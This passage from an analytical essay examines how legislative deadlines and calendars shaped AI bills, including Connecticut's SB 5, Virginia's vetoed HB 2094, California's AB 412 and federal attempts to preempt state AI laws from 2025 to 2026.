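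This fits the laboratory finding that negotiators reach better agreements when they can bundle several issues. Lamont's unbundled proposal to ban cellphones in schools shows the risk he avoided. It passed the House but died in the Senate when the session ended at midnight on May 6. The Senate majority leader said it didn't have the votes, according to Connecticut Public's *Here are some CT bills that didn’t pass in 2026* (2026).

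Other things had changed besides the bundle. The attorney general backed the bill from the first days of the session, and several House Republicans said it had addressed their concerns about small businesses. The bill also required less of companies. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, note that its rules on employment decisions focus on disclosure, require no risk assessments and don't mention algorithmic discrimination. Those rules apply only to systems deployed from October 1, 2027. The bill's success therefore doesn't show that SB 2 would have passed the House in 2025 if Ritter had allowed a vote.

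SB 5 was also late by one measure, because Maroney's amendment replaced its entire text on the day the Senate voted, 15 days before the session closed. But the House, which made no changes, then had ten days to read the new text, more than three times the wait that California's constitution requires.

### Virginia's HB 2094

Virginia's House Bill (HB) 2094 got further than SB 2, since both chambers passed it. It would have required companies to disclose the risks and limits of AI systems used in important decisions about people, and to try to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Plural Policy's *High-risk artificial intelligence; definitions, development, deployment, and use, civil penalties* (2025) records the bill's history.

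| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| January 7 | A member files the bill |
| February 4 | The House passes it, 51 to 47 |
| February 19 | The Senate passes its own version, 21 to 19 |
| February 20 | The House accepts the Senate's version, 52 to 46 |
| February 22 | The session ends |
| March 11 | The legislature sends the bill to the governor |
| March 24 | The governor vetoes it on the last day allowed |
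| April 2 | The House sustains the veto |

Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, objected to what he called "a burdensome artificial intelligence regulatory framework" that would undermine Virginia's economic growth, according to Baker Botts' *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025). The National Law Review's *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) reports that he put the cost of compliance for AI developers at nearly $30 million, which he thought would deter start-ups, and argued that a rigid law couldn't keep up with a fast-changing industry. IAPP (2025) reported that he also pointed to steps Virginia had already taken on the state government's own use of AI.

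Legislators could have answered some of these objections by disputing the cost estimate, exempting small companies or reducing the paperwork, but by March 24 they had been out of session for a month. A Virginia governor has until 30 days after adjournment to act on a bill that arrives with fewer than seven days left in the session. The two chambers agreed on HB 2094 only two days before adjournment, so Youngkin didn't have to state his objections while legislators could still rewrite the bill.

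Virginia legislators return for a "reconvened session" each spring, but they can't rewrite a vetoed bill there, only override the veto or let it stand. An override takes two-thirds of both chambers, which is 67 of 100 delegates and 27 of 40 senators if everyone votes. HB 2094 had never won more than 52 votes in the House and 21 in the Senate. The 2025 session lasted one day, and legislators had to handle 157 vetoes, 159 sets of amendments and 205 budget recommendations, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Virginia Viewpoint* (2025). Schmidt (2025) reported in *Democrats fail to override Youngkin vetoes in largely symbolic showdown* that the House tried to override 13 vetoes, knowing it would lose, and that the Senate didn't take up any.

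Youngkin could have proposed a narrower version of HB 2094 instead of vetoing it. A Virginia governor can send a bill back with amendments, as Cardinal News (2025) explains. Youngkin did this with about 160 bills in 2025. One of them, HB 1642, restricts the use of AI recommendations in decisions such as sentencing and parole. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025) shows that he clarified the role of the human decision-maker and removed a clause that let people challenge the use of an AI tool.

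The calendar therefore explains why legislators couldn't reply to the veto, but it probably doesn't explain the veto itself. With another month in session, the sponsors would have learned what Youngkin objected to and could have offered concessions, but they would still have needed either his consent or 15 more votes in the House and six in the Senate. The business lobby had also left the sponsors little time to respond. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) wrote to Youngkin on February 19, the day the Senate passed the bill, asking him to veto it and complaining that nobody had properly analyzed its effect on smaller businesses.

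### California's AB 412

A deadline can delay a bill without killing it, as happened with California's Assembly Bill (AB) 412. The bill would have required developers of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, to tell copyright owners whether they had used their work for training. In July 2025 legislators made it a "two-year bill", carrying it over to 2026. *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out* (Mullin, 2025), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, called the delay a significant victory. The foundation, a digital rights group, had opposed the bill because of the burden on small developers.

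A delay like this helps both sides. Opponents avoid the law for at least a year and can hope that the sponsor loses interest or accepts a weaker version. The sponsor avoids a vote that might fail and keeps the bill's place in the process. Maroney did not have this option in Connecticut, where SB 2 had to go back through its committees and the Senate in 2025.

August 31, 2026 was the last day for most votes in California's two-year session, and bills can't carry over to the next session. AB 412 was delayed in 2025 but was still eligible to pass the following year, so counting it as dead at the end of 2025 would have been a mistake. Its outcome in 2026 remains unconfirmed.

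It is also unclear why legislators put the bill off. The label "two-year bill" applies whether a sponsor needs more time to fix the text, lacks the votes, or is waiting for a court to settle a related dispute.

### The federal ban and the budget bill

Congress can also override state AI laws after they pass, which is called preemption. This is hard to do through an ordinary bill because most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to end debate. Supporters of preemption have therefore looked for must-pass bills to attach it to.

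In May 2025 the US House passed a budget bill that would have banned state regulation of AI for ten years. Republican leaders were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority. The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions that have little to do with the budget out of such bills. MultiState's *Connecticut’s AI Bill Sheds Major Mandates* identified that rule as the ban's next obstacle. The ban was still in the bill when it reached the Senate floor, so the rule didn't stop it.

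On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill, hours before passing the rest. President Trump had supported the ban and wanted to sign the bill by July 4. The final Senate vote was 50 to 50, and the vice president broke the tie.

A must-pass bill can carry a ban on state AI laws as long as few of its supporters would rather lose the bill than accept the ban. Suppose 53 senators want a budget bill and 50 votes are enough because the vice president will break a tie. If two of the 53 would vote against the bill over the ban, it still passes with 51 votes. Most of the 51 may dislike the ban, but they want the budget more. If five would vote against it, the bill has only 48 votes and fails unless its leaders win back two of the five or drop the ban.

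With two months left before a deadline, leaders can try shortening the ban or exempting some kinds of law, but with three days left, removing the ban is the quickest way to save the bill. As the deadline nears, legislators find it harder to oppose the whole bill and easier to give up any one part of it.

Reconciliation also let the ban's opponents force a vote on the ban alone, because senators can offer almost any number of amendments before the final vote. Senators could then protect state laws without voting against tax cuts, which defeated the purpose of attaching the ban to a budget bill.

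The 99 to 1 vote overstates how much senators opposed preemption. Once the ban was clearly going to lose, its supporters gained nothing by voting to keep it. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the push for the ban in the Senate, voted to remove it. It is also unclear how much the July 4 target mattered. The president had chosen that date, and Congress could have missed it without losing the bill, so it was much less binding than Connecticut's midnight deadline. The ban might have failed even if the vote had been held in September.

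### The defense bill

Within five months, Republicans were again seeking support for language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, November 2025). They were most likely to attach it to the defense authorization bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades.

The defense bill looked like a better place for the ban in one respect, because opponents might never have had a separate vote on preemption. Leaders of the two chambers negotiate the bill's final text in private and then ask members to vote yes or no, so opponents had to stop the ban before the text came out. But unlike a reconciliation bill, the defense bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore some Democrats, which gave opponents more ways to threaten it.

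The defense bill became law in December 2025 without the disputed ban, as the budget had. Two failures to attach it to must-pass bills are too few to establish a rule, and such bills do sometimes include AI measures. Connecticut's 2025 budget included several, but they were small and had little organized opposition.

### The executive order and the 2026 drafts

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported that the order worried officials in California, which had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state. A president can issue an order at any time without a vote, so Trump didn't have to attach this one to a must-pass bill. An order can't repeal a state law, but it can direct federal agencies to sue states or withhold money from them. The federal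 government later joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado.

The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, and it has contested every federal attempt since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Agencies may be able to override state rules where Congress has given them that power, so particular cases are open to dispute.

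The order doesn't appear to have slowed the states much. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that Connecticut passed SB 5 despite it, and the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order. These reports can't show how many bills legislators weakened or never introduced because of federal pressure. At least one legislator, Republican state senator John Kissel of Connecticut, had already cited the Trump administration's support for AI in 2025 as a reason not to pass SB 2.

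In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override some state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The draft differed from the 2025 ban in duration, and it also came with a federal framework and had a Democratic sponsor. Any bill outside reconciliation would need Democratic support to reach 60 votes in the Senate.

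The draft would have preempted state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That would probably threaten California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois more than Connecticut's notices to job applicants, though much would depend on how the final text defined "development". The draft would also have extended through fiscal year 2035 a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks. Because that law expires unless Congress renews it, including it would give the bill a deadline. It would also give members who care about cybersecurity a reason to vote for the whole bill.

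In separate talks, Cruz, who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had been working on an AI safety bill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that these talks had stalled by late September 2026. Cruz said the committee could now take up a bill only in the "lame duck" session, between the November election and the start of the next Congress.

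Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws by early December 2026. Its two-year term ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then expires. Supporters of such a law have a few weeks to attach it to a year-end defense or spending bill. After that, they would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which will have different members.
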